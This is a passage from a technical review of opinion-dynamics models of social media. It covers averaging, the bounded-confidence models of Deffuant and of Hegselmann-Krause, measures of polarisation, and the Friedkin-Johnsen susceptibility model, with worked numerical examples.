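# Opinion-dynamics models of social media: confidence bounds, susceptibility and what they predict about polarisation

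## What an opinion-dynamics model of social media contains

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how opinions in a group change as its members influence one another. The field began in social psychology and statistics between the 1950s and the 1970s, and physicists, computer scientists and economists have since joined it. Its models are deliberately crude, with a number representing a person's view on an issue and a rule for how that number changes when the person meets another view. Modellers use proofs or computer simulations to work out where a population's opinions end up after many such encounters. Researchers now use these models to study whether a personalised feed makes its users' opinions converge or drift into opposed camps, and how the answer depends on the feed's design.

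Most of the models are agent-based, meaning that they represent each person separately as an "agent". Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, contrast them with macroscopic models, which describe only how the overall distribution of opinions changes. According to *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025), an agent-based model needs at least a network of who can influence whom, a starting opinion for each agent and a rule for updating opinions. On social media, an algorithm called the recommender selects much of what people see, partly based on how they responded to earlier posts. A full model of a platform therefore has four parts: the users' opinions, a rule that selects what each user sees, a rule for liking, clicking or watching, and a rule that updates the opinions.

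### The four parts

An opinion is a position on one issue. Formats range from a yes-or-no vote to the 11-point scale of the European Social Survey, but theoretical models with continuous opinions usually use a number from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1 (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025, *Opinion dynamics*). Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics*, use the example of the claim that COVID-19 vaccines are safe and effective, where −1 is complete rejection, 0 is neutrality and 1 is complete support. In their model, each post or video has a fixed position on the same scale, called its stance. An opinion x on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 2x − 1 on the −1-to-1 scale. Distances double, so a gap of 0.3 on the first scale is a gap of 0.6 on the second, and distance parameters from papers that use different scales are comparable only after conversion.

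The selection rule can be as simple as drawing another person at random. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, replaced the random draw with one that favours people with similar opinions. The chance of meeting someone whose opinion is at distance d is proportional to d^(−γ), where γ sets the strength of this bias. At γ = 0 the draw is random. At γ = 1 a person at distance 0.1 is four times as likely to be drawn as a person at distance 0.4, and at γ = 2 sixteen times as likely. In this model anyone can meet anyone. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) instead uses a network of one-way follows, as on Twitter (now X). Users see posts from accounts they follow as well as recommended posts, and they can change whom they follow.

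Sîrbu and colleagues build the preference for similar views into the feed. If the recommender has to learn that preference, the model also needs a rule for how users react. In Davidson and Ye's model, users can like a video, dislike it or do neither, with probabilities that depend on the gap between their opinion and the video's stance. Separately, they watch some fraction of the video, and they watch more when their opinion and the video are on the same side of neutral. Likes, watching time and a video's general popularity then determine what the recommender is likely to show next. This creates a closed loop in which recommendations change opinions, opinions change engagement, and engagement changes the next recommendations.

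Models differ in which items they count as influence when updating a user's opinion. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), where language models play the users, an agent states its opinion again after every post it reads, although the opinion may stay the same. In Davidson and Ye's model, the fraction of a video that the user watches sets the video's weight in the update. A like affects later recommendations but has no direct effect on the opinion. *Segregation Before Polarization* counts only concordant posts, those that agree with the user's view, and leaves the opinion unchanged if the feed contains none. A modeller could also count only what the user liked or shared.

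Whether a model counts every post a user sees or only the posts they like can determine its result. For example, a user might see nine opposing posts and one agreeable post, and like only the agreeable one. This feed pulls the user strongly towards the other side if every post counts, but not at all if only liked posts count. In the second case, adding more opposing posts would have no effect.

To get a prediction, the modeller gives the users starting opinions, repeats the cycle many times and records the final distribution. Several parts of the process are random, so a single run is weak evidence. Davidson and Ye, for instance, simulated 500 users over 1,000 steps and repeated each setting 50 times.

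### Why averaging ends in consensus

The oldest update rule is averaging. The social psychologist John French proposed a version in 1956 to study social power, meaning a person's ability to sway a group. In French's version everyone moves to the plain average of the opinions they are exposed to, their own included. The statistician Morris DeGroot generalised the rule in 1974 as a way for experts to pool their probability estimates, and allowed unequal weights. In symbols,

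xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t and wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to j. The weights are never negative, and each person's weights add up to 1.

Proskurnikov and Tempo illustrate it with three people in a line. The two at the ends average their own opinion with that of the person in the middle, who averages all three. Suppose opinions range from 0 to 1, and the first two people in the line start at 0 and the third at 1. After one round their opinions are 0, 0.33 and 0.5. After two they are 0.17, 0.28 and 0.42, and in the long run all three settle at 2/7, or about 0.29. If only the middle person had started at 1, the group would have settled at 3/7, so the better-connected person has more social power in French's sense.

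Averaging produces this convergence in other groups too. A weighted average cannot lie outside the range of the values that go into it, so the highest opinion in the group never rises and the lowest never falls. Provided that everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, the gap between the two closes and the group reaches consensus from every starting point if and only if at least one person's influence reaches everybody else, directly or through others. Without that self-weight, the group may never reach consensus, because two people who each fully adopt the other's opinion will swap views for ever.

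This is a weak condition. Two tightly knit camps satisfy it as soon as one member of one camp gives some weight to one member of the other, although agreement may then take very long. Simple averaging therefore produces agreement too easily, and modellers have to explain why disagreement lasts. Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Social Influence*, trace the problem to Robert Abelson, who wondered in 1964 "what on earth one must assume" to get the two-peaked distributions of opinion found in studies of divided communities. Robert Axelrod asked in 1997 why differences persist if people grow more alike whenever they interact.

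Some models keep the averaging but let people stay partly attached to their initial opinion. Others change how people respond to a distant view. They may move closer to it, ignore it or move away from it, which is called repulsion. Flache and colleagues sort most of the literature by these responses. If people always move closer, a connected population reaches consensus. If they ignore views that are too far from their own, the population can split into separate clusters. In both cases, opinions stay within their initial range. With repulsion, opinions can leave that range, and two camps can push each other to opposite ends of the scale.

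In Davidson and Ye's platform model, though, a moderate population can become radical without any repulsion if the recommender keeps serving extreme videos. The update keeps each user's opinion within the range of the user's own opinions and the stances shown, but those stances run from −1 to 1.

A model's advice about feeds can reverse if it includes repulsion, where people move away from views far from their own. In *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), a platform that ignores opinions when it selects posts reduces divisions as long as people only move closer to each other. When distant views repel people, the ranking of platform designs over a limited time reverses. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, likewise found that personalisation is predicted to raise or lower polarisation depending on how people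 are assumed to respond to other views. Only experiments on people can settle which response to assume.

### Confidence bound and step size

A model in which people ignore distant views needs a number for "distant". That number is the confidence bound, ε: the largest gap at which another view still has influence. A different number, the step size μ, is the fraction of the gap that the user closes after accepting an exposure. For a user with opinion x who sees a post with stance s, the rule is

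new opinion = x + μ(s − x) if |s − x| ≤ ε, and x otherwise.

The confidence bound determines whether a post influences a user at all, and the step size determines how far the user moves towards it. Suppose a user at 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale sees a post at 0.6, a gap of 0.4. With a confidence bound of 0.3, the user stays at 0.2, whatever the step size and however many times they see the post. With a bound of 0.5 and a step size of 0.5, the user closes half the gap and moves to 0.4. With the same bound and a step size of 0.1, the user moves only to 0.24, but ten such exposures would bring them to about 0.46.

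The order in which a user sees posts also matters. Suppose the user with the bound of 0.3 and a step size of 0.5 first sees a post at 0.4. That post is within the bound, so the user moves from 0.2 to 0.3. The post at 0.6 is now exactly 0.3 away, which is also within the bound, so it can influence the user even though it would have had no effect if seen first.

The confidence bound and the step size vary independently across people. In *From classical to modern opinion dynamics*, Noorazar, Vixie and colleagues (2019) warn that authors use "homogeneous" both for populations with one shared bound and for populations with one shared step size, although a population can be uniform in one and mixed in the other. The bound also doesn't have to be a sharp cut-off. In *On personal recommendations in social networks*, Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026) replaced the cut-off with a bell-shaped (Gaussian)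 influence function, under which the effect of a recommendation fades smoothly. Susceptibility, the weight a person gives to influence relative to their initial opinion, is separate from both the bound and the step size.

### Measuring where the opinions end up

Consensus means that all opinions end at, or very near, one value. Researchers do not agree on terms for the other outcomes. Shirzadi and colleagues use "polarization" for any stable outcome with several opinion groups, while Noorazar and colleagues use it for two distinct groups, which need not be extreme. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2016), in *Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures*, separated nine senses of the word, including the distance between the two most extreme people and the number of different positions held. It helps to distinguish three outcomes. Fragmentation is a split into separate clusters,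 polarisation is a wide spread of opinions, usually into opposed groups, and radicalisation is movement towards the ends of the scale.

For fragmentation, Sîrbu and colleagues compute the effective number of clusters,

C = (Σ cᵢ)² / Σ cᵢ²

where cᵢ is the number of people in cluster i. Two equal clusters give 2. A cluster with 90% of the population and another with 10% give about 1.2, so stray individuals barely affect the result.

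A common measure of polarisation is the average distance from the mean opinion x̄ in a population of n people:

D = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − x̄|

Bramson and colleagues double this average distance so that its maximum on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1 rather than 0.5. Davidson and Ye also double it, but their scale runs from −1 to 1, so the maximum is 2. Sîrbu and colleagues instead use the average distance between pairs of people. They acknowledge that this measure distinguishes poorly between clusters and an even spread, so they consider it together with the number of clusters.

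For radicalisation, Davidson and Ye take the mean squared opinion,

R = (1/n) Σ xᵢ²

which makes sense only on a scale centred at 0. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* uses the mean absolute opinion for the same purpose.

The measures can give conflicting results even with only four made-up users on the scale from −1 to 1. The distances here omit the factor of 2.

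| Opinions of the four users | Effective number of clusters (C) | Average distance from the mean (D) | Mean squared opinion (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1, −1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| −0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

If the users begin as in the top row and all end at 1, the number of clusters falls to 1 and the average distance falls to 0, as expected under consensus, but the mean squared opinion, R, quadruples to its maximum. R equals the variance of the opinions plus the square of their mean, so it can rise either because opinions spread out or because they all shift to one side. The cluster count does not reflect how far apart the camps are, so it is 2 for camps at −0.2 and 0.2 and also for camps at −1 and 1. The average distance is larger for the evenly spread population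 in the bottom row than for the two camps in the top row, although the evenly spread population contains no camps. A claim that a feed "increases polarisation" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

### Opinion polarisation and hostility between camps

All these measures concern what people think about an issue, but much of the public worry about polarisation is about the dislike that supporters of one political camp feel for the other. Political scientists call this dislike affective polarisation, and they call the distance between opinions ideological polarisation. Mehlhaff (2025), in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*, estimated the two separately for 92 countries over 49 years.

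Ideological and affective polarisation may still be related. *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) proves that, if people dislike an opposing group more the further its average opinion lies from their own, greater ideological polarisation around the line between the groups implies greater affective polarisation. The converse need not hold, and the assumption about dislike may fail, since two camps at −0.2 and 0.2 could detest each other for reasons unrelated to the issue on the scale.

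A model with one number per user cannot also represent hostility between users. Researchers who want to study hostility have to add it as a separate quantity with its own rule, as in *What Contributes to Affective Polarization in Networked Online Environments?* (2025), an agent-based model of antagonism towards perceived political adversaries. Without that addition, a simulated feed that brings opinions closer together gives no direct evidence that its users would like one another more.

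## Theory: people who ignore opinions too far from their own

Around 2000, two groups independently offered a simple answer to Abelson's question about lasting disagreement: people average their opinions only with those who already think roughly as they do. Guillaume Deffuant's group wanted to understand how European farmers take up environmentally friendly practices. The philosopher Rainer Hegselmann and the mathematician Ulrich Krause started from the older averaging models and from Abelson's question itself. Researchers call both groups' models bounded-confidence models. Both use opinions from 0 to 1, and all bounds below are distances on that scale.

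### The two update rules

In 2000, Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, let two randomly chosen people meet at each step. If their opinions x and x′ differ by less than the confidence bound ε, each moves towards the other by the step size μ:

new x = x + μ(x′ − x)

new x′ = x′ + μ(x − x′)

If the difference between two people's opinions is larger than the confidence bound, neither person changes their opinion. The step size lies between 0 and 0.5, and at 0.5 both people move to the midpoint between their opinions.

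Two years later Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, had everyone update at once. In each round, every person moves to the plain average of all opinions within the bound, their own included:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1/nᵢ(t)) Σ xⱼ(t), summed over all j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

where nᵢ(t) is the number of people within i's bound at round t. This is DeGroot's averaging with one change: the weights depend on the current opinions, so they shift from round to round. That makes the model non-linear, and the matrix methods that settle DeGroot's model no longer work. Hegselmann and Krause proved a few general results and relied on simulation for the rest.

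In social media terms, the pair model is like a user reading one random person's post at a time. The Hegselmann-Krause model is like a user reading everyone's posts, ignoring those too far from their own opinion and adopting the average of the rest. Neither model includes a recommender, so any clusters form because users ignore distant opinions, not because a feed favours similar views.

### How clusters form

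Suppose five users in the Hegselmann-Krause model start with opinions of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With a confidence bound of 0.15, no user is within reach of another, so their opinions never change. With a bound of 0.22, they reach consensus in six rounds.

| Round | User A | User B | User C | User D | User E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
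| 2 | 0.15 | 0.233 | 0.4 | 0.567 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.261 | 0.4 | 0.539 | 0.608 |
| 4 | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.4 | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| 5 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.4 | 0.477 | 0.477 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the first round, only A and E move. Each has a neighbour on one side only, so averaging pulls them inwards, while B, C and D have neighbours at equal distances on both sides. After the third round, A is 0.208 away from C, close enough to take C's opinion into account. After the fifth, the largest distance in the group is 0.154, so everyone averages all five opinions and the group agrees.

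With a sixth user, F, at 1, the same bound produces two camps. Each user still starts within 0.22 of the next, and the ends still move inwards, but there are now two users in the middle, C and D, instead of one. After three rounds, C is at 0.411 and D at 0.589. A and B have moved up to 0.192 and 0.261, so both are within C's bound, and together they outweigh D. In the fourth round they pull C down to 0.363, while E and F pull D up to 0.637. The gap between C and D is now 0.274, wider than the bound. One round later, three users are at 0.313 and three at 0.687.

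Hegselmann and Krause found the same process in larger groups. People at the ends of the opinion range move inwards and form clusters, which attract people from the less crowded areas next to them. People in the centre move last and may split into separate groups.

Once a gap between neighbouring opinions is wider than the bound ε, it never closes. Everyone below the gap is more than ε away from everyone above it, so people average only with others on their own side. Their opinions therefore never move into the gap. The argument also holds for the pair model, as long as everyone has the same bound.

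The six users split into clusters because they keep revising whom they listen to. If they had kept listening to the neighbours they started with, they would have formed a connected chain with fixed weights, and ordinary averaging would have brought them all to 0.5. *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models* (Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz, 2016) calls the neglect of distant views a "critical theoretical ingredient" in explaining clusters. In the six-user example, this neglect produces clusters only if users update whom they ignore as opinions change.

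In the pair model, the outcome also depends on chance. With the original five users, a bound of 0.22 and a step size of 0.5, if A happens to meet B first and D then meets E, the opinions become 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7. Both gaps are 0.3, wider than the bound, so the group has permanently split into three clusters after two meetings. According to a 2007 survey by the mathematician Jan Lorenz, *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, someone who could decide who meets whom, and when, could force or prevent consensus over a large range of bounds, and a recommender has some of that control.

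For large populations, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues (2001), in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, describe the pair model by the density ρ(x), the share of people near each opinion x. When the bound is small, the density changes at the rate

∂ρ/∂t = −(ε³/2) μ(1 − μ) ∂²(ρ²)/∂x²

The minus sign makes this a diffusion equation run in reverse, so bumps in the distribution grow instead of flattening out. People move towards any opinion that is slightly more common than those near it, leaving fewer and fewer people in between, until only narrow peaks remain.

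### How many clusters, and at what bound

Deffuant and colleagues estimated the number of clusters from the space each one needs. Two lasting peaks should lie at least 2ε apart, because anybody in between will be drawn into one or the other. The outermost peaks should lie at least ε from the ends of the scale. Each peak therefore takes up about 2ε, and a scale of length 1 has room for about 1/(2ε) peaks, rounded down. A bound of 0.2 gives two clusters and a bound of 0.1 gives five. Their simulations, with 250 random starts, roughly matched these estimates.

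The rule counts only major clusters. Deffuant and colleagues excluded what they called "wings", a few per cent of the population left near 0 and 1. Lorenz's survey shows that such small clusters are part of the model, not accidents of random pairing. He calculated the shares of an unlimited population across 1,001 opinion classes, and small clusters still appeared at the extremes and between the major clusters. Simulations with few people often miss them because a cluster with a tiny share of the population may contain nobody.

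The pair model therefore has two consensus thresholds. With bounds of 0.5 or more, everyone ends in one cluster. Below that, small groups split off at the extremes, but a large central cluster remains until the bound falls to roughly 0.27, where it divides in two. Papers that report thresholds near 0.3 and 0.5 may therefore both be right about the same model.

The Hegselmann-Krause model reaches consensus at a smaller bound and produces no minor clusters. In simulations with 625 people and random starting opinions, Hegselmann and Krause counted 38 surviving opinions at a bound of 0.01, two camps at 0.15 and consensus at 0.25. Lorenz puts the threshold for consensus at about 0.19. Another calculation that he reviews gave 0.22, and part of the difference may come from whether the number of opinion classes is odd or even. If it is odd, the people in the middle share one class and can only move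 together, but if it is even, they occupy two classes, which can separate, much as C and D did.

These figures assume that everyone can hear everyone. In *On the Consensus Threshold for the Opinion Dynamics of Krause-Hegselmann*, Fortunato placed the model on social networks and conjectured from simulations that only two thresholds are possible. If people's average number of contacts grows without limit as the population grows, the threshold stays near 0.2. If that average stays finite, the threshold rises to 0.5. Accounts on a large platform follow a tiny fraction of the others, so the higher threshold may be more relevant.

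In the basic pair model, step size has little effect on the number of major clusters and mainly determines how long they take to form. It can also affect which cluster a person joins. With a step size of 0.5, a person who starts about halfway between two future clusters can end up in either, depending on whom they meet. Deffuant and colleagues found that with steps a tenth as large, nearly everyone joined the nearer cluster. Smaller steps also shrink the minor clusters, according to simulations that Lorenz reviews.

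Population size also has only a mild effect in the pair model, where it changes the running time and the variation between runs. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, it can change the outcome. The six users above split at a bound of 0.22, although a very large population would agree at that bound. *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics* (Lorenz, 2006) compares two groups of different sizes, both with evenly spaced opinions and a bound of 0.17 times the initial range. Only the larger group reaches consensus.

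The starting distribution of opinions is the least understood influence on the outcome. Nearly every study that Lorenz surveyed in 2007 began with opinions spread evenly over the scale, and he listed the effect of other starting distributions as the most important open problem. *On the mathematics of the one-dimensional Hegselmann-Krause model* (Wedin, 2022) still describes the dynamics as "exceedingly subtle" and sensitive to the exact starting positions. Real opinions on a divisive issue are rarely spread evenly, so comparing a measured confidence bound with 0.19 or 0.27 is not enough to conclude whether a platform's users will agree.

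### Why nobody leaves the initial range

Both basic models only average existing opinions, so everyone stays within the initial range. If all users start between 0.3 and 0.7, no confidence bound, step size or order of meetings will produce a user at 0.8.

The pair model is even more restrictive. When two people move towards each other by equal amounts, the sum of their opinions stays the same and the gap between them shrinks. The population's mean opinion therefore never changes, and neither the average distance from the mean (D) nor the mean squared opinion (R) can rise. When a population spread evenly from 0 to 1 ends in two camps, Weisbuch and colleagues give 0.33 and 0.66 as typical positions. If the camps are equal in size, D falls from 0.25 to about 0.17, and R, measured on the scale from −1 to 1, falls from 0.33 to about 0.11.

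So the split into two camps comes with a fall in polarisation. Hegselmann and Krause called any outcome with two camps polarisation, but this report calls what the basic models produce fragmentation. These models cannot explain how a moderate population becomes extreme. That requires an outside source of extreme content, people who influence others without shifting their own opinions in return, or repulsion. In one version of the pair model with repulsion, which Lorenz reviews, people can become stuck at the ends of the scale while those in the centre form clusters as usual.

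### What Hegselmann and Krause overlooked

Hegselmann and Krause summarised their simulations as moving in order from many surviving opinions to two camps to consensus as the confidence bound grows. Hegselmann (2023) partly withdrew this account in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*. He wrote that the transitions are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic", and that a group that agrees at one bound can split at a larger one. People who become more open to other views can therefore end up more divided.

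Lorenz had described the effect in 2006. When he lowered the bound step by step, consensus gave way to two camps, as expected, but then returned over a range of even lower bounds. At about 0.16 of the initial range, the population forms three large blocks within eight rounds and appears to have settled. But two small groups remain, one on each side of the central block, and they draw the blocks together extremely slowly because each is within the bound of both its neighbours. In the calculations for his 2007 survey, the slowest run at any bound took 21,431 rounds. A simulation that stops when movement becomes very small will therefore record three clusters, even though the population would eventually reach consensus.

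The 2002 study could easily have missed such effects. It used bounds spaced 0.01 apart and averaged the results of 50 random starts at each bound, which blurs reversals that occur at different bounds for different starts.

Hegselmann's new method instead takes one starting distribution and finds every bound at which anything changes. It begins with the smallest gap between neighbouring opinions, since no smaller bound lets anyone influence anyone else. It runs the model at that bound and records the smallest distance, in any round, at which one person ignored another. That distance is the next bound that makes a difference, because any bound in between would leave who listens to whom unchanged in every round. The method then runs the model at the new bound and repeats the search. Hegselmann calls these bounds ε-switches.

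*Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics* (Molignini, 2025) gives an example with five users whose opinions start at 0, 0.18, 0.36, 0.68 and 1. Opinions change in the same way under every confidence bound from 0.36 to just under 0.375. After one round, the third user is at 0.305 and the fourth at 0.68. This gap of exactly 0.375 is larger than the bound, so they ignore each other, and the five users settle into two camps at 0.22 and 0.76. If the bound is exactly 0.375, the third and fourth users still listen to each other, and all five agree on about 0.42 after five rounds.

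Hegselmann's method requires exact fractions because ordinary computer arithmetic stores most decimal fractions with a tiny error. That error can put a gap of exactly 0.375 on the wrong side of a bound of 0.375 and turn consensus into two camps. Molignini proved Hegselmann's conjecture that the list of switches is finite for every starting distribution, so the method always finishes. Molignini also proved that stretching all opinions and the bound by the same factor changes nothing else, so the thresholds above double on a scale from −1 to 1.

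Smaller bounds still usually mean more clusters, but the reassessment undermines claims about a particular group at a particular bound. It also undermines any argument that a little more open-mindedness must bring a group closer to agreement.

### Unequal bounds and stubborn extremists

When people have different bounds, one person can influence another without being influenced in return. If a user with a bound of 0.4 meets one with a bound of 0.2 and their opinions differ by 0.3, only the first changes their opinion. A gap between two groups can then close, because people on one side still listen to the other.

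A few open-minded people can be enough to unite a population. Weisbuch and colleagues simulated 192 people with a bound of 0.2 and eight with a bound of 0.4. At first two large camps formed, near 0.35 and 0.75, as they would have without the eight. The open-minded people stayed between the camps, and when one of them met a camp member whose opinion was within 0.2 of their own, that member moved a little towards the middle. The camps came within 0.2 of each other and merged after about 12,000 encounters. Lorenz's survey reports that a mixture of bounds of 0.11 and 0.22 can also produce consensus, although both are well below what a population with a single bound would need.

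When influence runs only one way, the average opinion can change. Open-minded people move towards closed-minded ones, and the final consensus may lie far from the original average. Modellers of extremism build on this by placing a few people with very small confidence bounds at the ends of the opinion scale and open-minded people in between.

Suppose a user at 0.5 has a bound of 0.6, and two extremists at 0 and 1 have a bound of 0, so they never move. Both extremists are within the user's bound. With a step size of 0.5, meeting the extremist at 1 moves the user to 0.75. The extremist at 0 is now too far away to have any influence, and further meetings with the extremist at 1 move the user to 0.875, 0.94 and eventually almost to 1. If the user had met the extremist at 0 first, the user would have moved almost to 0 in the same way. With a bound of 0.3, the user would have ignored both extremists.

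In larger populations the moderates also influence one another. According to Lorenz, they may stay together in the centre, split between the two ends or drift together to one end, depending on the size of their confidence bound. In a regular network with mostly local contacts, the drift to one end appeared only after the modellers had replaced enough of the local links with random ones.

In these models, moderates can radicalise without repulsion, and their open-mindedness makes them vulnerable to it. Opinions still stay within the initial range, because the extremists were there from the start. Whether this applies to real platforms depends on whether moderate users move towards extremists when the gap between them is half the opinion scale, which the models assume. Lorenz himself calls the original extremism model "very stylized".

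In one of Hegselmann and Krause's variants, opinions reach the ends of the scale for a different reason: people listen further in the direction in which they already lean. Each person's listening range has a fixed total width, and the share of it that points towards 1 is mx + (1 − m)/2, where x is the person's opinion and m is the strength of the bias. At m = 0 the range is symmetrical. With m = 0.5 and a total width of 0.4, a person at 0.6 listens 0.22 upwards and 0.18 downwards. With a total width of 0.6, an unbiased population reaches consensus, but at a bias of about 0.4 it splits into two camps, which form further apart as the bias increases. At m = 1 the camps are at 0 and 1, because people at the ends no longer listen inwards and so stay there while the others move towards them.

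### Noise and gradual cut-offs

A gap is permanent only if nobody ever crosses it. Real people change their minds for reasons unrelated to the people they listen to, and a single such change can undo a split. For example, the six users who had settled at 0.313 and 0.687 can reunite if one member of the lower camp moves to 0.5 by chance. That user is then 0.187 from both camps, within the bound of 0.22. In the next round, the rest of the lower camp moves to 0.375 and the upper camp to 0.640. The camps come within reach of each other after the second round, and after the third all six users agree on 0.54.

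Noise doesn't always unite people. *Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Confidence Bounds* (Li, Luo and Porter, 2023) cites work by Chen and co-authors on a version of the Hegselmann-Krause model with noise from sources such as the media. Giving people different confidence bounds in that version could lead to larger long-run differences between their opinions, whereas without noise it tends to help consensus.

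A gradual cut-off raises a related problem if influence fades with distance but never reaches zero, because everyone then has some influence on everyone else. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2018), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II*, report how the condition for consensus under averaging extends to weights that change from round to round. Active weights must also stay above some fixed minimum, and the network must keep connecting everyone. A bell-shaped influence function on a bounded opinion scale meets these conditions when everyone can hear everyone else, so strictly speaking, such a model cannot produce permanent clusters.

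Yet Lorenz reports that versions of the pair model with smooth bounds gave much the same results as those with sharp ones. The two findings are compatible because the final consensus may take a very long time to arrive. If the weight of another opinion at distance d is exp(−d²/2σ²), with σ = 0.1, and two equal camps start at 0.2 and 0.8, each camp gives the other about 0.000000015 of the weight it gives itself. The camps would need nearly a million rounds to merge, so over any period of interest they are separate clusters. The prediction therefore depends on the length of the simulated period, much as it does in Lorenz's slow returns to consensus.

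### Bounds that change with experience

People may become more or less willing to listen over time, and the direction of that change reverses the result. Weisbuch and colleagues treated the bound as a person's uncertainty. Each opinion a person accepts counts as another sample, which makes them more certain and shrinks their bound. A population that would have agreed at a constant bound of 0.5 instead ended mostly in two clusters, at 0.42 and 0.60. These clusters are much closer together than those in the basic model because people were still converging when their bounds became too small for them to continue.

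In a run with an initial bound of 0.4, the two main clusters held 43% and 42% of the population, and the remaining 15% were in small groups. People in these groups had exchanged fewer opinions, so they were still less certain and more open to discussion than the mainstream, but they had nobody with close enough opinions to talk to.

In Li, Luo and Porter's model, successful contact makes people more receptive. Every linked pair has its own bound c, which changes after each interaction:

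new c = c + γ(1 − c) if the two opinions differ by less than c, and δc otherwise

Here γ and δ, both between 0 and 1, set how fast receptiveness grows and decays (this γ is unrelated to similarity bias). With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, a bound of 0.3 rises to 0.37 after a successful exchange and falls to 0.15 after a failed one. On a variety of networks, these changing bounds produced fewer major clusters (those with more than 1% of the population) than fixed bounds did, but opinions took longer to settle. Unlike with fixed bounds, two linked people can also converge on the same opinion through mutual contacts while their willingness to listen to each other shrinks towards zero.

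Neither rule is based on measurements of how people's bounds change. But they show that measuring a population's bounds once would not be enough to predict its future opinions, even if the rest of the model were correct.

### Several issues at once

Whether adding issues makes agreement easier depends on how the issues are linked. Lorenz reviews two cases. If people divide a fixed budget among several projects, so that more for one means less for another, adding projects lowers the confidence bound needed for consensus. If the issues are independent, adding more raises it, partly because each person listens only to others within some region around their own position, and that region becomes a smaller share of all possible positions as issues are added.

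The change is more abrupt when the issues are yes-or-no. Weisbuch and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with views on 13 such issues and let two people influence each other only if they disagreed on fewer than a set number. When that limit was above seven, everyone came to share the same views. A limit of three produced between two and seven sizeable groups, plus some isolated people, and a limit of two produced about 500 small groups. Even when people split into groups, the groups did not take opposite views. In an earlier version of this experiment, Deffuant and colleagues found that a typical pair of people differed on about six of the 13 issues, roughly what would be expected by chance.

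In these models, one overall distance decides whether two people listen to each other. Li, Luo and Chu (2025), in *Bounded-Confidence Models of Multi-Dimensional Opinions with Topic-Weighted Discordance*, let the answer differ by topic. For topic k out of K, the distance that counts is

dₖ = ω × (gap on topic k) + (1 − ω) × (average gap over all K topics)

where the topic weight ω runs from 0 to 1. Suppose two people are 0.1 apart on taxes and 0.5 apart on immigration, with a bound of 0.15. If only the topic at hand matters (ω = 1), they influence each other on taxes. At ω = 0.5 their distance on taxes becomes 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2, and they stop listening to each other even there.

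This coupling changed the outcome significantly when people's starting views on different topics were correlated, as political views tend to be. A single-issue model leaves out this spillover, so it may overstate how much two people who nearly agree on one question will influence each other about it.

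## Theory: how firmly people hold to their starting opinion

In bounded-confidence models, disagreement lasts because people ignore opinions too far from their own. In the model Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed in the 1990s, people listen to everyone they are linked to, however distant the opinions, and disagreement lasts because they keep giving some weight to the opinion they started with.

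### The update rule

In each round, a person takes a weighted average of the opinions around them, as in DeGroot's model, and then averages the result with their own initial opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0)

Each person's weights wᵢⱼ again add up to 1, and λᵢ is the person's susceptibility. At λ = 1 the person follows DeGroot's rule, and at λ = 0 they keep their starting opinion. Someone with a susceptibility of 0.7 who started at 0.2 and now hears an average opinion of 0.6 moves to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48.

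The model differs from DeGroot's because its last term contains the initial opinion, xᵢ(0). If that term contained the current opinion instead, the rule would be DeGroot's with a larger self-weight, and low susceptibility would only delay consensus.

Many papers use 1 − λ as their parameter. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), which extends the model to a series of discussions with votes, calls it stubbornness, and others call it resistance. A more serious problem is that researchers treat different versions of the model as interchangeable, according to *Dynamics of opinion polarization* (2022). One version, which *Countering Election Sway* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2025) calls the classic model, gives the initial opinion a weight of 1 and adds the weights of all the person's contacts. If each contact also has a weight of 1, susceptibility is 0.5 for a person with one contact and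 0.99 for a person with 99. Researchers who use this version for a platform may therefore unintentionally make the strong assumption that people who follow many accounts hardly care about their own starting opinions.

### Where opinions settle

Setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) gives the final opinions:

x(∞) = V x(0), with V = (I − ΛW)⁻¹(I − Λ)

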